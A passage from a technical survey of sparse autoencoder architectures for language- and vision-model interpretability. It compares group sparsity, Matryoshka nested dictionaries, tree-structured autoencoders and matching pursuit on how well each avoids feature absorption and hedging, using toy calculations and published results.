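| Same, latents grouped afterwards (partial correlations) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The middle rows are the fairer comparison, because a single latent cannot reconstruct a curved feature. They also show the weakness of taking groups from data, since two separate features that often occur together look like one group.

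Even in this favourable setting, some curved features were split between two blocks. Having exactly as many blocks as features didn't prevent this, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four split every feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand why. To reduce the splitting, they go through the blocks from strongest to weakest on each input and skip any that overlaps with one already chosen. If two blocks repeatedly overlap on the same feature, eventually only one of them represents it. On the correlated data, this method raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

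### The comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared SASA with ordinary methods on GPT-2, a small language model, using 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. SASA had 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active. The table gives mean absorption on the first-letter task and on ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours. The prediction score is 100% if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's next-word predictions as good as before.

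| Method | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% |

SASA's advantage on families is large, but the family test scores a whole SASA group, with six directions to cover a family, against single latents from the other methods. The first-letter test compares single latents for every method, and its ranking depends on the settings. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). SASA was also trained with normalised inputs and a gradual warm-up, while the other methods were not. Baker and Li's experience with variational autoencoders suggests that such details can matter.

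SASA's groups were somewhat harder to describe in words than single latents. Descriptions predicted the groups' activity with 83% accuracy, compared with 86–88% for single latents. But SASA's latents chosen to detect a family such as weekdays also identified the particular weekday with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best alternative.

### When the groups are wrong

Suppose a group contains latents for "dog" and "tax law", and an input about a dog gives readings of (3, 0.4), where the 0.4 is interference from other features. L1 with a threshold of 1 would set the "tax law" latent to zero, but the group penalty only shrinks it to 0.27, and block TopK leaves it at 0.4. Every input about dogs then weakly activates the "tax law" latent, which lowers its precision even if its direction is perfect.

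The directions may not stay perfect either. If training replaces the two directions with their normalised sum and difference, a dog of strength 1 gets the code (0.71, 0.71), which has the same norm as the original code (1, 0). The group penalty is therefore the same for the true latents as for two mixtures that both fire on every dog and every tax document.

An autoencoder with fixed groups learns what each group contains during training, so it can in principle avoid such pairs. It errs mostly when the groups are the wrong size. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, where every group had three dimensions, up to three unrelated line segments shared a group. Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty on unused directions helped only partly. Groups of width 10 that matched one-dimensional features used 7.1 directions on average without the penalty and 4.2 with it.

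No single group width is best for a language model either. On GPT-2, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 30, reducing SASA's group width from six to two lowered first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but all four of their selection rules failed. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so plain TopK favoured them. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the smallest blocks instead. The correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training did not find it. Once a feature had settled in a block, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

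A milder fix is to add an L1 term inside the groups, a combination known as the sparse group lasso. Jenatton and colleagues treat it as a two-level tree, with single latents below groups. With an individual threshold of 0.5 and a group threshold of 1, the readings (3, 0.4) first become (2.5, 0) and then (1.5, 0), so the reading for "tax law" drops to zero. But the L1 term brings back the incentive for absorption, even when parent and child share a group.

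## Nested dictionaries: Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, needs only an ordered list of latents, whereas a tree penalty needs someone to decide each latent's parent in advance. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation several times, first from a short prefix of the list and then from longer ones. Early latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general features at the start of the list and specific ones further on.

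### The loss

Let dᵢ be the direction of latent i. The first m latents form a prefix, whose reconstruction of the activation is

ĥₘ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b₂

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the squared errors over a set M of prefix lengths:

L = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², summed over m in M

The longest prefix is the whole dictionary, so the ordinary reconstruction error is one of the terms. If it is the only term, the autoencoder is flat.

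The encoder runs only once per activation. A rule such as BatchTopK selects active latents from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the ones it contains. Each reconstruction also reuses the previous one and adds the next group's contribution, which keeps the extra computation moderate. With five prefixes, training took about 50% longer.

In the fixed version, the researcher chooses the prefix lengths before training. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. In the random version, the lengths change with every batch. In their toy experiment, they used ten lengths per batch, drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes, and always included the full dictionary. On a language model, the fixed version scored only slightly better than the random one.

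*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a variant that draws a single prefix at each training step. On average, this weights each prefix's error by its chance of being drawn, so the distribution of prefix lengths determines the weights in the sum.

Training usually includes a small extra loss term that revives dead latents by making them reconstruct the full dictionary's error. *SynthSAEBench* computes this term separately for each prefix, because a short prefix leaves a much larger error for its dead latents to reconstruct. It reports better results with this change, especially at low L0.

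### The pressure against absorption

In the dog example, suppose the autoencoder has two latents, with the "dog" latent first, and the prefixes contain one and two of them. A golden retriever's activation is v₁ + v₂, which has a squared length of 2. If the "dog" latent doesn't fire, as in the absorbed dictionary, the short prefix reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. If the latent fires at strength 1, only v₂ is missing and the error is 1.

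| Activation | Share | Short-prefix error, {v₁, v₂} | Short-prefix error, {v₁, u} |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both dictionaries still reconstruct everything exactly at full length, so they differ only in the error of the short prefix. Putting u first doesn't remove this difference, because the short prefix would then have no error on golden retrievers but an error of 1 on every ordinary dog, or 0.75 on average.

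The sparsity penalty still favours absorption, but now it has to outweigh the prefix error. Suppose the L1 penalty applies to both prefixes. Keeping the "dog" latent active on a golden retriever then adds λ to the short prefix's penalty and 0.59λ to the full code's, but removes an error of 1. If we compare codes at full strength, the true dictionary has the lower loss as long as λ is below about 0.63. A penalty that large would weaken every latent by almost a third, so useful values of λ should be well below this limit. Under flat sparsity, any λ above zero favours the absorbed dictionary.

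### Two toy trees

An informal experiment posted on a forum in December 2024 tested this idea on features arranged in a tree. Each child appeared with a fixed probability when its parent was present, and never without it. The features had perpendicular directions in 30 dimensions and strengths close to 1, and each autoencoder had as many latents as there were features. In the flat autoencoder, parent latents did not fire when their children did. In most runs of the nested autoencoder, every latent fired whenever its feature was present. In the rest, a few latents, usually just one, got stuck and failed to do so.

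Bussmann and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 latents, one per feature, in 20 dimensions. On average 1.23 features were active per input, and training lasted 40,000 batches of 200 inputs. In the flat autoencoder, parent latents were again inactive when their children were active, and the child latents had directions close to the parent's, as expected from absorption. The nested autoencoder kept the parents active, and each of its directions matched one true feature apart from small remaining overlaps.

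These tests are fairly easy because there are as many dimensions as features, so nothing has to be in superposition. Bussmann and colleagues show the match in heatmaps and activation plots but don't give a recovery score. The nested autoencoder also had a controller that adjusted the penalty until L0 reached its true value, which the paper lists among the parts specific to the nested version. If the flat autoencoder didn't have this controller, the comparison changed two things at once, and a wrong L0 can damage a dictionary on its own. However, the flat result agrees with the earlier absorption experiments, so the controller probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

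### Why short prefixes mix parent and child

The small leftover overlaps turned out to matter. In the forum experiment, each parent latent's direction contained a little of its children, and each child's direction contained a small negative amount of its siblings. A commenter suspected that random sampling was to blame, because a child's latent sometimes has a chance to absorb its parent when no sampled prefix separates the two. The experimenter then included every possible prefix in every batch and got the same mixing. (That was the better of two runs; the other failed to represent one feature at all.)

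The commenter next reduced the problem to one parent, present on 30% of inputs, and two mutually exclusive children, each present on 40% of the parent's inputs. The nested autoencoder, with prefixes of one and three latents, showed the same overlaps. So did a flat autoencoder with a single latent, which mixed both children into the parent. The assumption behind nesting, that a narrow autoencoder represents general features cleanly, therefore failed in this case. For an autoencoder without a bias, the eigenvector calculation from the dog example gives the single latent a cosine of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child.

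Chanin and colleagues later named this failure hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) faces a related obstacle in proving that nesting makes the first latent match the parent. The average activation also contains every child's direction, so the proof needs an extra assumption about the data or the training.

The dog example shows how large the effect should be. Leave out the sparsity penalty and let the short prefix's error count β times as much as the full one. If the first direction tilts by an angle θ from v₁ towards v₂, the lowest total error is at

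tan 2θ = (2/3) · β/(1 + β)

With equal weights (β = 1), θ is about 9°, compared with 17° for a latent trained alone. The second latent reduces the tilt because a tilted first direction reconstructs ordinary dogs badly, and the second latent can correct this error only by taking a negative value.

At 9°, the "dog" latent fires about 16% more strongly on golden retrievers than on other dogs. The second direction becomes −0.16v₁ + 0.99v₂, with a small negative component of the parent. The forum experimenter had noticed that parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present, and had also seen the negative parent component, but could not explain either. The negative components of siblings have a similar cause. If the "dog" latent contains some "poodle", the "golden retriever" latent has to cancel it.

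Whether the mixing is an error is debatable. One reply pointed out that the commenter's inputs form three clusters with fairly similar directions, one for the parent alone and one for each child. A latent meaning "one of these three" would reasonably point somewhere between them. The commenter answered that the goal should be to recover the true features, at least in toy models, where they are known. The commenter also had little faith in a method's results on real networks if it fails on simple examples without superposition.

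The commenter's position seems right for a toy test, since the parent and child can be told apart here. Some inputs contain the parent alone, which reveals its direction exactly, whereas the combinations of colours and shapes include no such inputs.

### Balancing the prefix weights

In the dog calculation, lowering β to 0.25 reduces the tilt to about 4°. With β at zero, the autoencoder is flat and absorption returns. Chanin and colleagues therefore looked for a weight in between. Their loss gives each prefix its own weight:

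L = Σ βₘ (‖h − ĥₘ‖² + λRₘ)

where Rₘ is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents. They reasoned that the two failures push the parent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child, so the parent's latent fires more strongly when the child is present, and absorption adds a negative amount, so it fires less. At the right weight the two should cancel.

They tested this on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent was active on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children was active on 15% of the inputs where the parent was active. The autoencoder had four latents, with a short prefix containing only the first. When β was infinite, meaning that only the short prefix trained the first latent, that latent took on positive amounts of all three children. When β was zero, it took on negative amounts. At β = 0.25, the autoencoder recovered all four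 features almost perfectly.

The balance is harder to find when child features differ in frequency. With three children active on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the first latent hedged slightly with the most common child, and absorption still affected the rarest. Hedging grows with a child's frequency, so one weight cannot suit all three. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for separate latents.

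The experiment shows that a balance exists, but not that training would find it without help. Training started from the true dictionary, so the experiment tested whether it would stay there. The researchers also chose the weights by comparing the result with the true features, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues first studied a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. A flat autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A nested autoencoder with 25,000 latents had specific latents for these names and a general one that still fired on them. In the forum version of this experiment, the nested autoencoder's best match had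 a correlation of 0.98 with the original female-words latent, while the best match in a flat autoencoder of the same size fired only on forms of "she". The nested autoencoder still seemed to absorb some features, though less often.

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained nested BatchTopK autoencoders on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared them with six flat architectures trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

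| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The prefix error predicts the tenfold drop in absorption, and the toy models also predict the loss of reconstruction quality. The true dictionary needs more active latents per input than the absorbed one, so a method that avoids absorption has fewer latents left for other features at the same L0. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its next-word predictions were about as good as with the flat autoencoders at larger L0s, so the missing variance may have had little effect on those predictions.

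Absorbed latents should also share decoder directions, since each child's direction contains its parent's. The nested autoencoders' directions overlapped less. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions, it explained 55% of their variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the nested one.

Two measures of concept erasure tested whether latents isolate a single concept. In spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman, then switch off the latents for gender to see whether it can identify the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse. The nested autoencoders did considerably better than all six alternatives on both measures. They also beat BatchTopK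 at every L0 on sparse probing, which covered 35 classification tasks, but were the best of all the methods at only some L0s. Their latents were about as easy for language models to describe as BatchTopK's.

These gains mostly persisted as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas the flat methods often got worse. This also fits the toy models, in which extra latents create more opportunities for absorption.

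Hedging is harder to check because the absorption rate cannot detect it. A hedged parent latent still fires on its children, so it scores perfectly even though its direction is wrong. There are indirect signs of hedging in a variant where Bussmann and colleagues stopped the longer prefixes from influencing the earlier latents, much like the infinite β of the toy experiment. Absorption fell further at low L0, but sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and next-word prediction all got worse, as one would expect if hedging had replaced absorption.

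Chanin and colleagues tested balanced weights on the same layer, with five prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. They set the full dictionary's weight to 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant for each step to a shorter prefix, training ten autoencoders per constant. A constant of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both the flat autoencoder and the equally weighted one on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and the number of latents per first letter, while absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal, however, improved as the weights on the shorter prefixes rose. The researchers don't fully understand why, since this metric should measure the same thing as targeted probe perturbation.

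Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving short prefixes less weight. For prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, they used weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of equal thirds. This improved next-word prediction but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal, so they kept equal weights. The two papers' results agree on spurious correlation removal. The best weights for a real network probably depend on what the autoencoder is for.

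Nesting brought no gain on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where the board provides a list of known features. The nested autoencoders covered those features about as well as flat ones at low L0 and slightly worse above an L0 of about 150. Bussmann and colleagues give these results less weight because the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses up much of its capacity. But this was their only test on trained networks against a predefined list of features.

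Dalili and Mahdavi found the reverse of the main result on GPT-2. Their Matryoshka autoencoder had more first-letter absorption than BatchTopK, although it had less absorption on families of concepts. The model, the dictionary size and the L0 of 120 all differed from the Gemma test, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and that separate training runs may not find the same useful features.

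The method has nevertheless spread quickly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, uses an added Matryoshka loss.

### Nesting by strength in CLIP

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka for a different kind of nesting. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Their autoencoder reconstructs each activation from its strongest latent, then from its two strongest, then from its four strongest, and so on, and sums the errors. The nested sets therefore depend on the input, and no latent has a fixed place in the order.

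On ImageNet images, the equally weighted version left 0.2% of the variance unexplained with about 25% of latents active. Giving more weight to the smaller sets cut the active share to 17% but raised the unexplained variance to 0.7%. An L1 autoencoder with the same error as the equally weighted version activated 45% of its latents.

This is a better trade-off between sparsity and error, but not evidence about absorption. In the dog example, nesting by strength favours the absorbed dictionary, because reconstructing from the strongest latent alone is equivalent to TopK with K = 1.

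### An order, not a tree

Nesting by position works only if parents get earlier positions than their children. A feature gets an early position if it reduces the short prefixes' error, which depends on how often and how strongly it fires. This strongly favours common features. In another of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders, with 36,864 latents, on average 22 of the 32 active latents came from the first 2,304. By a rough calculation, a latent in this first group fired about 60 times as often as one in the last group.

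When a parent and child have equal strength, the parent always has the advantage because it fires at least as often, but a strong child can reverse this. In the dog example, a single latent would lean towards "golden retriever" instead of "dog" if the child were more than twice as strong as the parent. The forum commenter gave a more extreme case, with a parent of strength 2 on 30% of inputs and a child of strength 10 on 15%. Their average squared strengths are 1.2 and 15, and the first latent would have a cosine of 0.98 with the child. The commenter expected absorption to follow, but added that such cases might never occur in real language models.

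A rare parent can also be left out of the early groups because more common features fill them. With fixed prefixes, swapping two latents in the same group doesn't change the loss, so a child can absorb a parent in its own group as easily as in a flat autoencoder. More than half of the latents in the 65,536-latent dictionary are in the last group. Random prefixes can separate any two latents, but they rarely separate neighbours, so the forum experimenter expected absorption to persist where the parent appears without the child about as often as the child appears.

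Using more groups leaves fewer unseparated pairs. On Gemma-2-2B, ten groups gave slightly less absorption than five, but clearly worse next-word prediction and latents that were harder to describe. Three groups gave more absorption than five, but better next-word prediction.

Even when the latents are in the right order, the order doesn't identify each child's parent. For example, "golden retriever" comes after "dog", but also after thousands of unrelated latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) criticizes earlier hierarchical autoencoders in general for learning features at several levels without identifying which ones are related.

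Researchers can look for links between general and specific latents after training. To compare autoencoders of different sizes, Bussmann and colleagues measured how closely a specific latent's activity matched a more general latent's on the inputs where the specific latent fired. They scaled the result by the ratio of the two latents' maximum strengths and drew a link if the scaled result exceeded 0.6. Many latents had several parents, so to draw a tree they kept only each latent's strongest link to a parent.

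## Explicit feature trees and step-by-step encoders

Three newer architectures store the parent-child links that nested dictionaries lack. A fourth, the matching-pursuit autoencoder, stores no links and relies on the order in which it selects latents.

### A small dictionary behind each parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, builds on a finding by two of the same authors that language models represent a general concept such as "dog" with its own direction, and that the breeds differ from one another within a small subspace. A corgi's representation is the "dog" direction plus a vector for what makes a dog a corgi, much as a golden retriever is v₁ + v₂ in the running example.

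Their hierarchical autoencoder copies this arrangement. An ordinary TopK encoder selects the 32 strongest parent latents. Each parent has a small dictionary of 16 or 64 children, which the encoder uses only when the parent is active. For parent j, a matrix Pⱼ reduces the activation h to four or eight numbers. A small encoder reads these numbers and keeps only the strongest child. A second matrix Qⱼ then maps that child's contribution cⱼ back to the full space:

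ĥ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Qⱼcⱼ), summed over the active parents

The main part of the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.1‖h − ĥ_top‖²

where ĥ_top uses the parents alone, so the second term works like the error of a short prefix. Two smaller terms discourage overlap between parents and large latent values.

A child cannot fire without its parent, so if the golden retriever latent is a child of "dog", "dog" must fire whenever that latent does, but it can still fire too weakly. If "dog" fired at only 0.2 on golden retrievers and the child supplied the missing 0.8v₁, the full reconstruction would still be exact. Only the error of the reconstruction from parents alone would rise, from 1 to 1.64, which adds 0.064 to the loss after weighting.

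The children add little computation because the encoder skips those whose parents are inactive. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, 16,384 parents with 16 children each give 262,144 children, which by a rough count add less than 2% to the top-level encoder's computation.

Muchane and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with flat TopK autoencoders. It reconstructed activations better, and with 64 children per parent it matched a flat autoencoder that needed four times the computation. However, each of its 32 active parents can also have an active child, so it may use up to twice as many latents per input as a flat autoencoder with K = 32, which could account for some of the gain.

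It also had less first-letter absorption, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for the flat autoencoder. The greater overlap suggests fewer duplicate latents for the same concept in different languages.

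None of the main experiments used data with known features. The evidence that the learned links are meaningful is mostly examples, such as a "marriage" parent with children for divorce and engagement, or a "Bay Area" parent with a child for Stanford. These groupings are plausible, but the Stanford example links a region to a place within it, rather than a category to one of its types.

An independent test on images was much less favourable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder, including a hierarchical one with 361 parent latents, each with 16 children. They measured how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another, since a child should respond to a narrower range of images than its parent. Almost no child in the hierarchical autoencoder passed this test.

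They also found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but tends to fire more weakly as the child fires more strongly. The gate does not prevent this, as the calculation with 0.2 shows.

A flat TopK autoencoder did better on meaning than one with a built-in tree. After training, Grandien and colleagues linked the flat autoencoder's latents according to how often one fired when another did. About a third of the latents were in the resulting graph, and children were usually more specific than their parents. A reasonable hierarchy could therefore be recovered from the flat autoencoder, and building in a tree did not improve on it. The result may not carry over to the much larger dictionaries that Muchane and colleagues trained on text.

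### Why firing together is not enough

Linking latents after training usually relies on what Cao, Nhat and colleagues call activation coverage in *Tree SAE*. It is the share of a child's active inputs on which the parent is also active:

coverage = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which the child fires)

A true parent should have a coverage near 1, but an unrelated latent can too. For example, a latent that fires on every input has a coverage of 1 with every other latent, including those for "golden retriever" and "tax law".

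Cao and colleagues found a milder version of this in a trained autoencoder. One latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the more specific latents they examined. Weak firing causes a similar problem. Another latent responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". It covered two sensible child latents, but it also covered one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was only weakly active.

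Their added requirement, the reconstruction condition, is that both latents help to rebuild the child concept. Let d* be a unit vector along the concept's full direction, and let dₚ and d_c be the decoder directions of the parent and child. The score is

S = min(d* · d_c, d* · dₚ)

so it is high only if both directions are close to d*. In the dog example, a golden retriever's full direction is (v₁ + v₂)/√2. The true latents v₁ and v₂ each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. If a perpendicular "tax law" latent took the place of "dog", the score would be 0.

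Comparing directions alone isn't enough either. The absorbed dictionary {v₁, u} also scores 0.71, because u matches the full direction exactly and v₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. Coverage rules out this dictionary, since its "dog" latent never fires on golden retrievers. Cao and colleagues give a real example in which a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the "Monday" direction than the time latent was.

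In a real network d* is unknown, so the researchers estimate it with a linear probe trained to separate the inputs that activate the child latent from all others. The score therefore depends on the probe. In the dog example, a probe can separate golden retrievers from everything else, including other dogs, by reading v₂ alone. The estimated direction would then be v₂, and the true parent would score 0. The sensible parent did score well in the time example, so real probes can keep some of the parent's direction. Still, a low score doesn't prove that a link is bad.

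### How Tree SAE trains and links its latents

Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers. Each latent has at most one parent, always in an earlier layer, and a gate sets the latent to zero whenever that parent is inactive. This guarantees perfect coverage for every stored link, so coverage cannot measure whether the links are good.

The reconstruction condition enters through the loss, which is that of a nested dictionary with one prefix ending at each layer. Cao and colleagues analyse one child concept with one parent and one child latent. If their directions are perpendicular and have cosines sₚ and s_c with d*, and both latents fire at their best strengths, the summed error is

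(1 − sₚ²) + (1 − sₚ² − s_c²)

The first bracket is the error of the parent alone. If the child provides the whole reconstruction and the parent is unrelated, the sum is 1. If the parent and child contribute equally to the reconstruction, the sum is 0.5. The ordinary loss contains only the second bracket, which is zero in both cases, so it does not favor a related parent.

But the sum is lowest, at 0, when the parent copies the child concept and the child contributes nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. The analysis covers a single concept. A parent with several different children could not copy them all, so this outcome is probably less common in practice.

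Training also revises the links between parents and children, based on loss rather than meaning. For each possible parent, it adds up the loss on the inputs where that parent is active, then gives more children to parents with larger totals. Only latents that have stopped firing move to a new parent. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 5 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets two because 12/2 is still more than 5, and the second gets one. Halfway through training, any latents that are still not firing lose their parent and can fire freely.

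No one has tested Tree SAE on data with known features. Cao and colleagues trained it on layer 5 of GPT-2 with 24,576 latents and compared it with TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAE's absorption was about as low as Matryoshka's and lower than TopK's, and it reconstructed activations better than both.

Tree SAE also produced far more pairs that passed the hierarchy test, which counts a pair if both latents are among the five closest to the child's probe direction. The test applies the condition that motivated the loss, so Tree SAE had an advantage. The absorption result is more independent evidence, but it shows no clear gain over a nested dictionary without links.

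### Learning links from similarity

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four autoencoders together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each reconstructs the whole activation by itself, so a child doesn't add detail to its parent's reconstruction as it does in the other two trees. Instead, a parent's contribution should match the combined contributions of its children. For each parent p with children C(p), the loss includes

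0.01 ‖zₚdₚ − Σ z_c d_c‖², summed over c in C(p)

Training also randomly replaces a parent's contribution with its children's when computing the reconstruction error, with a 5% perturbation rate. A parent and its children must therefore be roughly interchangeable.

Every 5,000 steps, the training method assigns each latent outside the smallest dictionary a parent, which is the latent in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent, because some features may not belong in any hierarchy. Training then continues with the new links, and the added loss makes linked latents more alike. Luo and colleagues call the result a forest because it contains many separate trees. In one tree, a latent for time in general splits into one for days and another for longer periods.

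The dog example shows how this design differs from the others. If a golden retriever has one active latent in the larger dictionary, that latent has to represent the whole activation v₁ + v₂. Within a single dictionary this would be absorption, but here "dog" can still have its own latent in the smaller one. A recovery score that uses v₂ as the child's direction would still give the golden retriever latent a cosine of only 0.71.

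The main experiments also used data without known features, namely 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 50 at each level. The baseline was a set of separately trained autoencoders of the same sizes, which the researchers linked afterwards by the same similarity rule.

The forest's parents and children fired together more often than the baseline's, and a language model judged more of the pairs to be hierarchical. Luo and colleagues also tested the links by predicting that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was. The mismatch was 21.3 for the full method, about 22.2 without the random swaps and 29.7 without the added loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from the loss. A child could still fire without its parent because there is no gate to prevent it.

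Joint training barely reduced reconstruction quality. At the largest size, the forest explained 71.0% of the variance and the baseline 71.2%. The forest scored 0.92 on an absorption metric where higher is better, compared with 0.84 for the baseline, but at the smallest size the baseline was slightly ahead, 0.988 to 0.983. Luo and colleagues compare their absorption result with earlier findings for Matryoshka autoencoders but do not include one as a baseline, so it is unclear whether the links add anything to what nested training would achieve.

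### Choosing latents one at a time

The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, by Costa, Fel and colleagues, uses matching pursuit. It starts with a residual r equal to the activation minus the bias. At each step it chooses the latent j with the largest reading along its direction, dⱼ · r, and then makes two updates:

zⱼ ← zⱼ + dⱼ · r

r ← r − (dⱼ · r)dⱼ

It repeats this until it reaches a set number of steps or the residual is small enough.

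If the overlapping unit directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have true strengths of 2 and 1, the activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8).

| Stage | Residual | Reading along d₁ | Reading along d₂ | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 | d₁, at 2.6 |
| After step 1 | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 | d₂, at 0.64 |
| After step 2 | (−0.38, 0.29) | −0.38 | 0 | none |

Using the initial readings as the code would count the overlap twice and give a squared error of 2.66. Matching pursuit reduces the error to 0.23, but its code of (2.6, 0.64) is still wrong because the first latent's strength includes part of the second's contribution. The final residual is perpendicular to d₂, the latest choice, but no longer to d₁. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that recalculates the strengths of all the chosen latents after each step, would recover 2 and 1 exactly here.

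The basic method works better when directions that are active together don't overlap. Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. For example, "golden retriever" and "poodle" could have a cosine of 0.6 as long as both are perpendicular to "dog". For a golden retriever, the readings are 1 for "dog", 1 for "golden retriever" and 0.6 for "poodle". Because only one breed is present, the residual is zero after two steps, and "poodle" never fires despite its overlap with "golden retriever".

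This explains why the encoder can use a correct dictionary, but not why training would find one. With the absorbed dictionary {v₁, u}, matching pursuit reconstructs a golden retriever in one step instead of two. A tight limit on steps therefore favours absorption, as a low K does in TopK.

Variation in feature strength can reverse this preference. The true dictionary reconstructs an activation av₁ + cv₂ exactly in two steps for any a and c. With the absorbed dictionary, the encoder chooses u first, which leaves a residual proportional to v₁ − v₂ unless a and c are equal. Later steps cannot fully remove this residual without negative readings, so the true dictionary has the lower error if the encoder can take as many steps as it needs.

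### Matching pursuit on toy data and real models

The toy test by Costa and colleagues had both of these helpful conditions. They adapted the tree from the Matryoshka experiments, with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features were parents, and three of these had three mutually exclusive children each. Strengths varied independently around 1.5, and an average of 1.36 features were active. The matching-pursuit encoder had no L0 target and ran until the residual was below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. The other autoencoders had to match the true L0.

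The researchers varied the similarity between sibling features, which share a parent. They scored how far the similarities between learned directions were from the true values within a level and from zero between levels, and took the median of ten runs. At sibling similarities of 0 and 0.3, matching pursuit recovered the features' directions and strengths. The L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. The Matryoshka autoencoder avoided absorption in some runs, but it gave siblings negative similarities that the true features did not have.

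At a similarity of 0.6, matching pursuit recovered only part of the structure. At 0.9 every method did poorly, although matching pursuit still separated the levels. Matching pursuit is the only one of the four architectures that its authors tested against known features in their main experiments, and the result was good. But the data were constructed to be conditionally orthogonal and had no superposition, unlike the data in SynthSAEBench's later tests of the method.

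On four pretrained vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the alternatives at the same L0. Adding steps after training never made its reconstruction worse, whereas raising K could make TopK's worse. On image and caption data from CLIP, matching pursuit produced more latents that responded to both pictures and text. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* also reports hierarchical features in a small experiment on handwritten digits.

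The vision dictionaries' directions overlapped more than those of other autoencoders, but the latents active on any one input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign of conditional orthogonality. Absorption would produce a similar pattern, because an absorbed parent and its child have overlapping directions but rarely fire together.

Later results fit the absorption interpretation better. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit showed clearly more absorption than TopK, although it reconstructed activations best. They limited the number of steps, which would favour absorbed dictionaries. When Grandien and colleagues built a graph from matching pursuit's latents on CLIP images, it was empty because similar latents so rarely fired together. Costa and colleagues say they did not intend the method to be a better autoencoder, and warn that its assumption may suit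 some data poorly.

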